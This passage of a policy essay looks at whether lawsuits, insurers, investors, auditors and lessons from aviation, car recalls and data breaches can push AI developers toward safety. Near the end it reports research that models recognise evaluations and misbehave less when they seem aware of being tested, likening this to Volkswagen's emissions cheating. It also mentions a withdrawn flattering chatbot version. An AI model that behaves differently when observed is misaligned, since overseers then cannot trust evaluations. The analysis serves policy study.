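The company declines even with strict liability and a court that works perfectly. It would also decline if the disaster cost $10 trillion, because it could still lose only $50 billion. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about bankruptcy, arguing that once a company has done enough harm to bankrupt it, it has no financial reason to care how much more it does.

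If the company is worth *W*, the precaution saves it 0.5 percent of *W*, so the company will spend $2 billion on the precaution only if *W* is above $400 billion. Alphabet and Meta are worth far more than that, so the problem is less severe for them. But a share price reflects expected future profits, and a disaster could destroy much of that value before a court collected anything.

Shavell found that negligence works better than strict liability when companies are judgment-proof. Suppose a court would excuse any company that had taken the precaution. Taking it would then remove the company's whole expected payment, 1 percent of *W*, instead of half of it, so a company worth more than $200 billion would take the precaution. But a later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability works better when precautions require money and not just effort. One reason is that a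 court can't take money that a company has already spent on safety.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. He therefore proposes that courts collect some of that liability in advance. When a company causes a smaller accident related to the feared catastrophe, courts would make it pay *punitive damages* on top of compensation.

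In the example above, the catastrophe costs $10 billion a year in expectation, of which the company would pay $0.5 billion. Suppose the same model also causes an average of one small accident a year, each doing $100 million in damage, and the precaution would halve the number of these too. A court that wanted to recover the missing $9.5 billion would add $9.5 billion in punitive damages to each small accident. The precaution would then save the company $4.75 billion in punitive damages, $0.05 billion in compensation and $0.25 billion in expected losses from the catastrophe. The total, $5.05 billion, equals what the precaution saves society, so the company would pay the $2 billion for it.

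The scheme depends on small accidents being much more common than the catastrophe. If they happened once in ten years, the punitive damages for each would have to be $95 billion, which a company worth $50 billion could not pay either. If a danger caused no small accidents first, there would be no punitive damages to collect. The company might also find a cheap way to prevent only the small accidents, and so escape the damages without making the catastrophe less likely. To avoid this, a court would have to estimate how much each measure that prevents small accidents also helps prevent the catastrophe.

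American law also makes such awards difficult. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 95 times the compensation.

Weil combines punitive damages with strict liability, and Noema compares developing frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. Ramakrishnan objects that courts have generally applied strict liability to those who use a dangerous thing, not to those who sell it. A gun shop, for example, is not strictly liable for a shooting. He also thinks the rule would suppress useful work. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused computer code written by its model, it would refuse code to the many people who wanted it for honest purposes. Weil and Shavell would answer this with subsidies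 for activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidised developer would still gain by refusing a particular request.

Ramakrishnan and Weil disagree more generally about how much to rely on tort law. Ramakrishnan and two co-authors had described it as mainly a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) replied that liability has the advantage of addressing the core policy problem directly. This reply is persuasive for harms that a developer can afford to pay for. For larger harms, it relies on punitive damages that no court has yet awarded, so Ramakrishnan's call for government or neutral experts to check developers beforehand looks safer.

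### What lawsuits over chatbots have changed

The best evidence that liability can change AI products comes from lawsuits over self-harm. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company's Character.AI service lets users talk to invented personalities. Other families also sued. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI on November 6.

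| Date | Change in the product | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line | Garcia's lawsuit, the same week |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | A lawsuit by two Texas families, days earlier |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT | The Raine lawsuit, about five weeks earlier |
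| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for users under 18 | Several lawsuits, a federal inquiry and new bills |

Ramakrishnan notes that several developers now watch for signs of distress in their users. The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, particularly for the early changes, which companies announced within days. But the prospect of paying damages may not have been the main reason for the changes, because each suit also brought newspaper coverage that worried parents and legislators. By the time Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, California had given people injured by them a right to sue, and senators had introduced a bill to ban them for children.

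These cases also suit the courts unusually well. The victims were identifiable and had grieving families, and the chatbots left a complete written record of the conversations. Even so, 13 months passed between Garcia's lawsuit and the end of open-ended chat for minors. A federal judge let most of her case go ahead in May 2025, but Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with four related cases. There was therefore no verdict on what care a chatbot company owes its users.

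Most of the plaintiffs were users or their families, whom a company might want to protect for commercial reasons too. Courts have also begun to receive suits over alleged harm to people other than the user. In December 2025 the executor of a woman's estate sued OpenAI after her son killed her, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusion that she was plotting against him. In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over sexualised images of her that its chatbot, Grok, had made. The company had already restricted the editing of pictures of real people the day before she sued, after regulators in several countries complained.

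### When insurers set the conditions

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careful clients less, require safety measures, inspect a client's work or refuse to pay a claim if the client broke the rules. In the judgment-proof example, full insurance at a fair price would cost the company $10 billion a year. If the insurer could see whether the company had taken the $2 billion precaution, it would charge only $5 billion to a company that had. The lower premium would give the company a reason to take the precaution, which the threat of a court judgment could not do.

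The company will not buy this insurance voluntarily, because it can lose only $50 billion of the $1,000 billion, and 95% of the premium would cover the rest. Shavell made the same point about the person with $30,000, for whom 70% of the premium would cover other people's losses. A government could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that this tends to improve safety when insurers can observe how careful their clients are, and to weaken it when they cannot. An insured company that nobody watches has even less to lose from an accident, a problem that economists call *moral hazard*.

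Insurers of AI developers would have to monitor some precautions that are hard to observe. Shavell contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can check cheaply, with how well a nuclear utility trains its operators, which is harder to check. Similarly, an insurer could probably check a developer's filter on dangerous requests more easily than whether its researchers follow up worrying test results.

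Trout asks when insurers reduce harm overall. He weighs the problems they could correct, such as overconfident founders and companies that couldn't pay for the damage they cause, against the moral hazard that insurance creates. He finds that insurers have the least potential to help with ordinary product failures, because customers already punish those, and the most with catastrophes that hit people other than the buyers. Insurers have sometimes failed badly, by underpricing policies to win market share or by encouraging clients to tick boxes and hide information.

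Trout recommends a narrow mandate for frontier AI, requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through a single specialised *mutual*, an insurer that its clients own. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, so it would want them to be careful. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with a pure *captive*, an insurer that belongs to the company it insures, because the developer would then be setting its own safety conditions.

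American nuclear power already works partly in this way. Operators must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site, and after a serious accident at any plant they all contribute to a shared fund. The law caps their liability at the combined total, about $16 billion, and the public would bear the rest. An AI insurance mandate would probably need a cap as well. Aon, an insurance broker, estimated that the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had $735 billion of capital in mid-2025. That would not cover the $1,000 billion disaster in the example.

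So far insurers have mostly moved away from large AI risks and towards small ones. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued clauses that let them exclude generative AI from general business liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them. An Aon executive told the newspaper that insurers could handle a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a fault in one model that caused thousands of losses at once.

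New companies cover some of what the older ones exclude. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian firm, began selling insurance through Lloyd's of London against AI systems performing worse than expected, and it later offered limits of up to $25 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, tests AI agents against its own safety standard before insuring them, as supporters of insurance envision. Both companies mainly serve businesses that use or sell AI applications, so their conditions are more likely to affect a travel agency's chatbot than a frontier developer's training run.

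Frontier developers have little insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in coverage for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money for claims and creating a captive, an insurance company that it would own.

### Whether investors punish failures

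Shareholders could also penalize a developer for an accident by selling its shares. Economists test this with an *event study*, which measures how much a company's share price moves around the date of an event, beyond the change expected from movements in the rest of the market.

The most famous drop in a share price after an AI mistake came on February 8, 2023. Alphabet lost nearly 8 percent of its value, about $100 billion, after Reuters found a false claim about a space telescope in an advertisement for Google's Bard chatbot. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by less than 2 percent that day. But Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, so investors may have worried less about accuracy than about Google falling behind Microsoft. If so, the drop would have encouraged Google to release products faster.

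Evidence from one company on one day is weak, but there are larger studies of cyberattacks. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) examined share prices around the disclosure of successful attacks on American companies. Shareholders lost significantly when the attackers took customers' financial information, but the researchers found no such loss when the attackers didn't take it. If investors treat AI failures similarly, they will punish harm to customers and mostly overlook harm to anyone else.

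Investors can overlook a safety problem even when it is public. In January 2026 xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, the same month that regulators were investigating Grok's sexualised images. The investors had probably agreed on the terms earlier, so this is weak evidence of how they would react to a new scandal. OpenAI and Anthropic also grew large as private companies, whose value becomes public only when they raise money or their staff sell shares. Researchers therefore have few share prices to study for the developers that matter most.

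### Regulators that compete for customers

Courts and insurers need someone who can judge whether a model is safe, and most governments have few people who can. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments should license private companies to do the work. In the chemical plant example, the scheme would run as follows:

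1. The government sets a result to achieve, such as a maximum rate of accidents for AI agents in industrial plants.
2. Private regulators apply for licences and show that their methods can achieve it.
3. Every developer of such agents must buy the services of one licensed regulator and follow its rules.
4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of a regulator whose clients have too many accidents.

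The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods of inspection, and could pay the salaries that attract AI specialists. They could also revise their rules faster than a legislature can. But they might compete by being lenient. Developers would prefer the regulator that requires the least of them, and only the threat of losing its licence would stop a regulator from lowering its standards. That threat works for common accidents, which the government can count, but it works badly for catastrophes, because a lenient regulator could have a perfect record until one happens.

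*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to compare ways the government could pay these regulators. If the government rewards regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, developers adapt to how closely the regulators look, and the regulators have little reason to invent better tests. The model gave better results when the government paid regulators by default but withheld the money from any that missed something they should have found.

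### California's two laws

On September 9, 2026, California enacted two laws about private AI auditors. SB 813 creates an official designation, "independent verification organisation", for expert auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. The enacted texts appear in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it require developers to have an audit? | No | No |
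| Whom does it regulate? | Auditors that want the state's designation | Anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with state law |
| May the audited company pay? | Yes, at market rates, but not according to the result | Yes, if the pay is reasonable |
| Who receives the auditor's report? | The law does not say; the agency and the Legislature get a yearly account of methods | The audited company |
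| When does it start to work? | The state must publish its criteria by January 1, 2028 | Auditors must register from January 1, 2029 |

The first version of SB 813 was closer to Hadfield and Clark's market than the enacted law is. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, it would have let private organisations certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. A later version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have had a state commission write minimum standards and a more demanding set for advanced safety. The enacted law contains neither the protection nor the commission. The Office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework".

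A developer may still want an audit to help it argue in court that it took reasonable care. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Plaintiffs could presumably use a bad audit against the developer, which is a reason to avoid a strict auditor or to have no audit at all.

Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature", arguing that AI auditing has no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. The final text requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only where appropriate ones exist, which is a partial concession to this objection. The same objection applies to SB 813, though its working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies are supposed to help identify standards.

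### Auditors whom the audited company pays

SB 813 forbids an auditor to accept a fee that depends on its findings, but the auditor still has a financial reason to please its client. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $2 million a year and would normally keep it for another five years. An honest report that embarrasses the developer could cost the auditor $10 million in future work. The auditor can also please the developer in less obvious ways, by agreeing to a narrow scope or by not insisting on access to an unreleased model.

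AB 1405 deals with some of this. Auditors may not assess systems they helped build, and must list what they could not examine. They may not punish employees who report misconduct to the state. An individual auditor may not seek a job at the audited company during the audit, but can join it once the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill would have imposed a 12-month wait. Because the report goes to the audited company, customers and insurers may never learn what the auditor found.

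Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much the method of payment matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random half of several hundred plants, the researchers arranged for auditors to be assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a common fund, and for other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

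Pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so repeat inspections would catch fewer false reports in AI. But the case for assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund does not depend on easy measurement. Neither California law provides for random assignment or a common fund. Developers that hire outside auditors under the White House accord have no legal duty to do so. AB 1405 allows the state agency to adopt further standards for auditors' independence before the register opens in 2029.

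## Learning from accidents: what other industries show

Auditors try to find faults before they hurt anyone, but much of engineering became safe because people studied faults that had already done harm.

The first jet airliner, Britain's de Havilland Comet, is a good example. In January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near Elba. The airline grounded its other Comets while engineers, who suspected a fire, made dozens of changes. The planes flew again in March, and two weeks later another one broke up. This time the government withdrew the Comet's permission to fly. Investigators put a whole fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, as happens on every flight, until the metal cracked from fatigue. De Havilland redesigned the plane, and its competitors also learned to guard against fatigue.

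People use a product, it fails, someone investigates, and engineers fix the cause. More people then use the improved product, which exposes rarer faults, and the cycle repeats. For this to work, failures must be frequent enough to learn from, visible, traceable to a cause and survivable. The changes made to the Comet between its two crashes did not help because nobody had yet traced the cause. A failure is survivable in this sense if society survives it. The 56 people on the two Comets died, but others were left to investigate.

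The loop can work even if customers don't punish the manufacturer. Many defenders of safety by default believe that customers do, and economists have tested this belief in several industries.

### Passengers and shareholders after a crash

Airlines insure themselves against most of the direct costs of an accident but cannot insure against lost bookings, so these should be the market's main penalty. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) estimated how much demand each airline would have had without its crash and compared this with actual demand. It found little or no effect on demand from crashes before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of an effect from later ones. Shareholders' losses were statistically significant but small compared with the total cost of the crash to society.

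Mitchell and Maloney's *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989) got a result more favourable to the market because it separated crashes by fault. Share prices fell for airlines that were to blame for a crash but did not change significantly for the others. Mitchell and Maloney attributed part of the loss to higher insurance premiums and the rest to brand damage.

Chalk's *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (1987) found that an aircraft manufacturer's shareholders also lost money, $21.3 million on average, after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. He concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not explain the whole loss. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein also found large movements in airline share prices after accidents, but they thought these movements reflected the use of the shares as short-term investments and gave airlines no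 direct motive to improve safety.

Part of the explanation for the weak response is that passengers cannot tell a safer airline from a less safe one. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety*, starts from the opposite assumption, that they can. A passenger then chooses the safer airline if

θ > (*p*H − *p*L) / (*S*H − *S*L)

where θ (theta) is how much she would pay to avoid being in a crash, *p* is the fare, *S* is the chance of a flight without a crash, and H and L stand for the safer and less safe airlines. Suppose L crashes once in 5 million flights and H once in 10 million, and H charges $1 more. The difference in risk is one in 10 million, so she should pay the extra dollar if avoiding a crash is worth more than $10 million to her. American transport officials value a life at more than $13 million, so many passengers would pay it if they knew the odds.

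Savage finds that mainstream airlines rarely charge higher fares for extra safety or sell cheap tickets with more risk, though in theory some airlines should do one and some the other. They seldom mention their safety records in advertisements, and statisticians usually cannot distinguish the records of similar airlines in the same region, so an airline that spent more on safety would expect nobody to notice.

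The airline would still spend money on safety, because a crash costs it an aircraft, staff time, compensation and higher premiums. If these come to $500 million, halving the risk of a crash from one in 5 million flights to one in 10 million saves the airline $50 per flight on average, and it will pay up to that much for better pilot training whether or not passengers notice. If the full cost to society is $1.5 billion, the training would be worth $150 per flight. An airline left to itself would turn down training priced between $50 and $150 per flight.

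### Product recalls

Carmakers recall defective models often enough to give economists a larger sample. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) studied the share prices of General Motors, Ford and Chrysler. After recalls in 1975–81, their shares fell by an average of about 2.5 percent over 11 trading days. Gerard Butters, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, put the shareholders' loss at about $200 per recalled car, compared with perhaps $50 to $125 in direct costs. Jarrell and Peltzman saw little sign that the market penalty for faulty products was too small.

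But the other two carmakers lost almost as much, 2.4 percent on average. If drivers were switching from unsafe Fords to Chevrolets, General Motors should have gained. Butters suspected that investors overreacted, but noted that they might also fear stricter regulation of the whole industry. He pointed out that costly recalls deter defects only if defects lead to recalls. The losses also occurred under existing regulation, so they can't show what investors would do without it.

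An experiment by Lynch, Miller and colleagues suggests another way one seller's failure can hurt the rest. They paid volunteers to trade goods of high or low quality, which buyers could tell apart only after paying. In some markets, sellers who delivered poor goods made buyers suspicious of all sellers, including honest ones. Building a good reputation was sometimes too expensive, because sellers had to deliver high quality at low-quality prices until buyers trusted them. When the experimenters enforced warranties, markets that had been working badly recovered almost at once.

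Later studies disagree about whether recalls lower share prices at all. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018), an undergraduate thesis, reports that when Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly reworked the original car data in 1988, leaving out recalls that overlapped with others, most of the effect disappeared. Stephan found no effect in a larger sample. *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, which covers recalls by American agencies across many industries, did find a significant fall, along with brief gains for competitors, as one would expect if customers were switching.

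| Study | Recalls | Effect on the company's share price |
|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 63 car recalls, 1975–81 | −2.48% |
| Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly | 29 of the same period's car recalls | −0.31%, not significant |
| Stephan | 201 recalls of at least 250,000 cars, 1980–2016 | +0.3%, not significant |
| *Product Recalls and Security Prices* | 1,460 recalls of many products, 1990–2014 | Significant fall |

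A small average loss could mean that investors don't care about recalls, or that they expect a certain number each year and have already allowed for them. Stephan prefers the second explanation.

Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, asked what a manager would learn from such losses. They studied 91 major car recalls with no earlier hint in the Wall Street Journal. On average, the companies' shares rebounded about a week later, recovering most of their losses. Lasting losses occurred mainly in 1977–78, when regulators were so active that companies recalled more cars than they built, and at Chrysler, which was financially weak. Managers who look at single cases may learn nothing useful. During the scandal over the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire in a collision, a Ford financial officer noticed that the company's shares fell on the day a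 court acquitted it and rose after it announced a quarterly loss.

Bromiley and Marcus also point out that the likelihood of a loss matters as well as its size. Suppose selling a defective car earns an extra $50 million and a recall would cost shareholders $200 million. Selling the car is profitable on average if the chance of a recall is below 25 percent, and that chance depends mostly on the regulator.

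Carmakers seem to learn from recalls, whatever happens to their share price. Kushwaha and two co-authors found that product reliability improved after recalls, and improved more where a company's car models shared parts. That is encouraging for AI, where thousands of products may share one underlying model and a single repair can reach them all, although a single defect can too.

### Data breaches

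Software is closer to AI than cars are, and its security record is less reassuring. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) argues that many systems are insecure because the people who could protect them do not bear the losses when they fail. For example, when an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove her wrong or refund her, whereas British customers generally had to prove the bank wrong. British banks therefore had less to lose, became careless and suffered more fraud.

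Anderson also noted that a computer owner might pay $100 for protection against viruses but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop criminals from using her machine to attack somebody else. Software companies gain most by reaching the market first and adding security later, because customers tend to stay with the product everyone already uses.

Investors have penalized companies only modestly for data breaches. In *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?*, Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006) examined 79 breaches and found that shareholders lost an average of about 0.6 percent on the day of the announcement, but the effect soon became statistically insignificant. This fits the finding of Kamiya, Kang and colleagues that shareholders lose significantly only when attackers take customers' financial information.

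The credit bureau Equifax suffered a much larger loss. In September 2017 it disclosed that hackers had taken personal data on about 147 million Americans. Its shares fell by about a third in a week and took about two years to recover. Most of the victims were not customers of Equifax, which sells credit reports to lenders. People cannot withdraw their records from it in protest. In 2019 the company agreed to pay up to $700 million to settle claims by regulators and victims.

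### Volkswagen and Boeing

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Customers had no way to detect the fraud and little reason to look for it, because they got good performance and fuel economy while other people breathed the exhaust.

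Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving Volkswagen diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment in the back, and published their results in May 2014. Regulators in California and Washington pressed the company for an explanation for more than a year. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, when the regulators threatened to withhold approval of its new models. Its shares lost about a third of their value within days. The scandal eventually cost it more than €30 billion, but in 2016 it sold more vehicles than any other carmaker in the world.

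The first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX was a visible failure with a fairly well understood cause, yet the fix came too late to prevent a second. A new flight-control system could push the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. In October 2018 this caused a Lion Air flight to crash in Indonesia. Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, warned pilots within about ten days, and Boeing began to rewrite the software. The FAA estimated internally that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The planes kept flying, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed for the same reason. The two crashes killed 346 people.

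Investors had not forced Boeing to act. Its shares were higher just before the second crash than before the first. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and the FAA did so two days later. The plane stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months.

The article *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent?*, on the advocacy website If Anyone Builds It, uses both companies to argue that cutting corners can be competitive. It attributes the misconduct to pressure to release better, cheaper products sooner than rivals, and doubts that either company is worse off for its culture. That goes too far for Boeing, which lost money every year from 2019 to 2024 and fell behind Airbus in deliveries. But most of the immediate cost came from regulators grounding the plane and from the compensation that followed. Airlines could not easily switch to Airbus,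 which had years of orders waiting. Customers of frontier AI may face a similar problem, since they also have few suppliers.

### How flying became safe

Despite Boeing's failure, commercial aviation is the best example of the loop at work. In *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024), Barnett and Reig Torra calculate that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell by a factor of about 39, from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

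Competing airlines bought better aircraft with the revenue from growing demand, and manufacturers had their own reasons to build safe planes. But customers could not have found out why a plane crashed, and competitors usually have no access to the wreckage, so governments created separate bodies to investigate. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, which the Federal Aviation Administration can make compulsory for every airline. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. American courts may not use the board's conclusions about the cause as evidence in a damages suit, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

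Aviation also learns from accidents that almost happen. In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an instruction about when it was safe to descend. A United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for telling other airlines. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry, with some protection from penalties for people who report honest mistakes.

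Savage found that airlines avoid competing on safety, which may have made them more willing to share safety lessons. An airline that advertised itself as safer than its rivals would have had a reason to keep those lessons to itself.

### Self-driving cars

Among AI systems, self-driving cars come closest to meeting the conditions for learning from accidents. Minor collisions are common, they happen on public streets, the cars record them in detail, and even the worst crashes involve only a few people.

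The rarest failures are still hard to measure. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car covers *n* miles without a death, its makers can be 95 percent confident that its death rate is below roughly 3/*n* per mile. Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Companies therefore start by measuring injuries, which are more common.

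Alphabet's Waymo has the best evidence. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer that caused serious injuries or worse. Human drivers would be expected to cause only about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so we can learn little about fatal crashes from the comparison. The researchers work for Waymo and had an interest in the result, but developers must report serious crashes to the federal government, and outsiders can check much of the data.

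Waymo has also needed outsiders to point out its mistakes. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. The company updated its software, but the district's cameras caught further violations. Waymo issued a formal software recall in December, while a federal investigation was under way.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, failed at the investigation stage. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. When Cruise's staff showed regulators the video, a poor internet connection interrupted it, and the staff did not mention the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24 and said one reason was that Cruise had misrepresented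 the accident. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide and later admitted to giving federal investigators a false report.

General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, so commercial pressure contributed to the closure. But the regulator had already taken the cars off the road within about three weeks of the accident, before anyone could know whether passengers would stay away.

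### Where general-purpose models fall short

Language models make many small mistakes, and developers can learn from these quickly. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, while a car recall can take years to reach every owner. Developers can make such quick corrections only to models that run on their own computers. A developer that has published a model's files cannot take them back, and other people can remove the safeguards.

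Many AI failures are harder to see than a car crash. People use models in private, and someone who loses money to a convincing fake message may never learn that a model wrote it. Causes are also harder to trace. A developer may have a complete record of a conversation, which is better evidence than the scraps of metal that investigators of the Comet airliner crashes had, but the record does not show why the model behaved as it did.

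Some failures may also appear only when models become more capable. Developers cannot observe how a model would use the ability to break into a computer network until it has that ability. Engineers can test a bridge with gradually heavier loads because steel behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching, but developers cannot assume this of AI models.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a human comparison group 0.92. Recognising a test need not change how a model behaves, but OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that models misbehaved less often when their reasoning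 showed awareness of a test. Changing how aware the models were also affected their behaviour, so the link was not just a coincidence.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests. An AI model can learn from its training to recognize tests and behave differently in them, even if nobody intends it to. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring cars on real roads, and the equivalent for AI is to monitor models in ordinary use. Monitoring can reveal bad behavior, but only after people have begun to rely on the model, and it will miss dangers that have not yet had occasion to appear.

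Loss of control over AI is the hardest kind of accident to learn from because humanity may not survive it. Researchers can study only smaller failures that resemble it, much as aviation investigators study near misses.

### What a count of AI incidents shows

A safety record needs a count of failures, and the available counts for AI in general are rough. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*, an opinion article in Newsweek, cites Stanford AI Index figures of 233 documented incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Wray, who runs an advisory firm, takes this 55 percent rise as evidence that safeguards are falling behind.

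It could equally reflect wider use. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and about 800 million in October 2025. If overall AI use had grown as much, incidents per user would have fallen by about 40 percent. This comparison is rough, because one chatbot's user count is a poor measure of how much people rely on AI, and many incidents involve other systems.

The total also depends on press coverage, because Stanford takes its figures from the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports. It can rise simply because journalists become more interested in AI, and it leaves out harm that nobody publicises. In many entries, people used AI to deceive others and the software did what they wanted. Every incident also counts equally, so a chatbot's false statement about a politician adds as much to the total as an attack by hundreds of AI agents like the one in July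 2026.

In aviation, a rise in reported near misses can be good news, since it may mean that pilots trust the reporting system. Airlines can check this against the number of flights and deaths. AI developers know how many requests their models handle and how often their own monitors find a serious problem, but they do not publish these figures in a form that lets outsiders calculate a comparable rate.

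## How long lawmaking takes

American officials knew by the 1930s that silica dust, which workers breathe in when they cut or drill stone, causes a fatal lung disease. In 1974 a federal research institute recommended roughly halving the amount allowed in workplace air. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) put a new limit on its agenda in 1997, published a proposal in 2013 and issued the final rule in 2016. It began enforcing the rule on building sites in September 2017.

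The *response lag* is the time from the first clear sign of a problem to a binding correction in force. For silica it was about 80 years if the deaths of the 1930s count as the first clear sign, and 42 years if the 1974 recommendation does. Governments have to get through seven steps in that time:

1. Notice the problem.
2. Agree that it needs a rule.
3. Draft the rule.
4. Pass it.
5. Write the technical standards that tell companies how to comply.
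6. Bring the rule into force, usually after giving companies time to prepare.
7. Enforce it.

Some steps can overlap, since engineers can work on standards while a legislature is still debating. OSHA's silica rule is an extreme case, and most of the delay came before the agency published a proposal.

### How long American agencies take

In *Multiple Challenges Lengthen OSHA's Standard Setting* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of seven years and nine months, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. GAO blamed the number of procedures OSHA had to follow, changes in its priorities, and the large amount of evidence courts demanded for each standard.

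Many legal scholars believe that such burdens have severely slowed American rulemaking in general, a problem they call *ossification*. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), using records of thousands of federal rules. They found that agencies still issued many rules, mostly in reasonable time, and that procedural requirements did not seem to hinder them much. Their later study of the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990 also found little support for ossification.

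The two results are compatible. GAO studied OSHA's most important standards and counted from when the agency took up the subject. The Yackees included many routine rules and concentrated on the time after an agency had published a proposal, which leaves out the years when the silica rule made no visible progress. A rule setting the format of AI developers' incident reports might take a year. A rule about when a developer must withhold a profitable model would face powerful opponents and disputes over evidence, so OSHA's record is the better guide to how long it would take.

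### The European Union's AI Act

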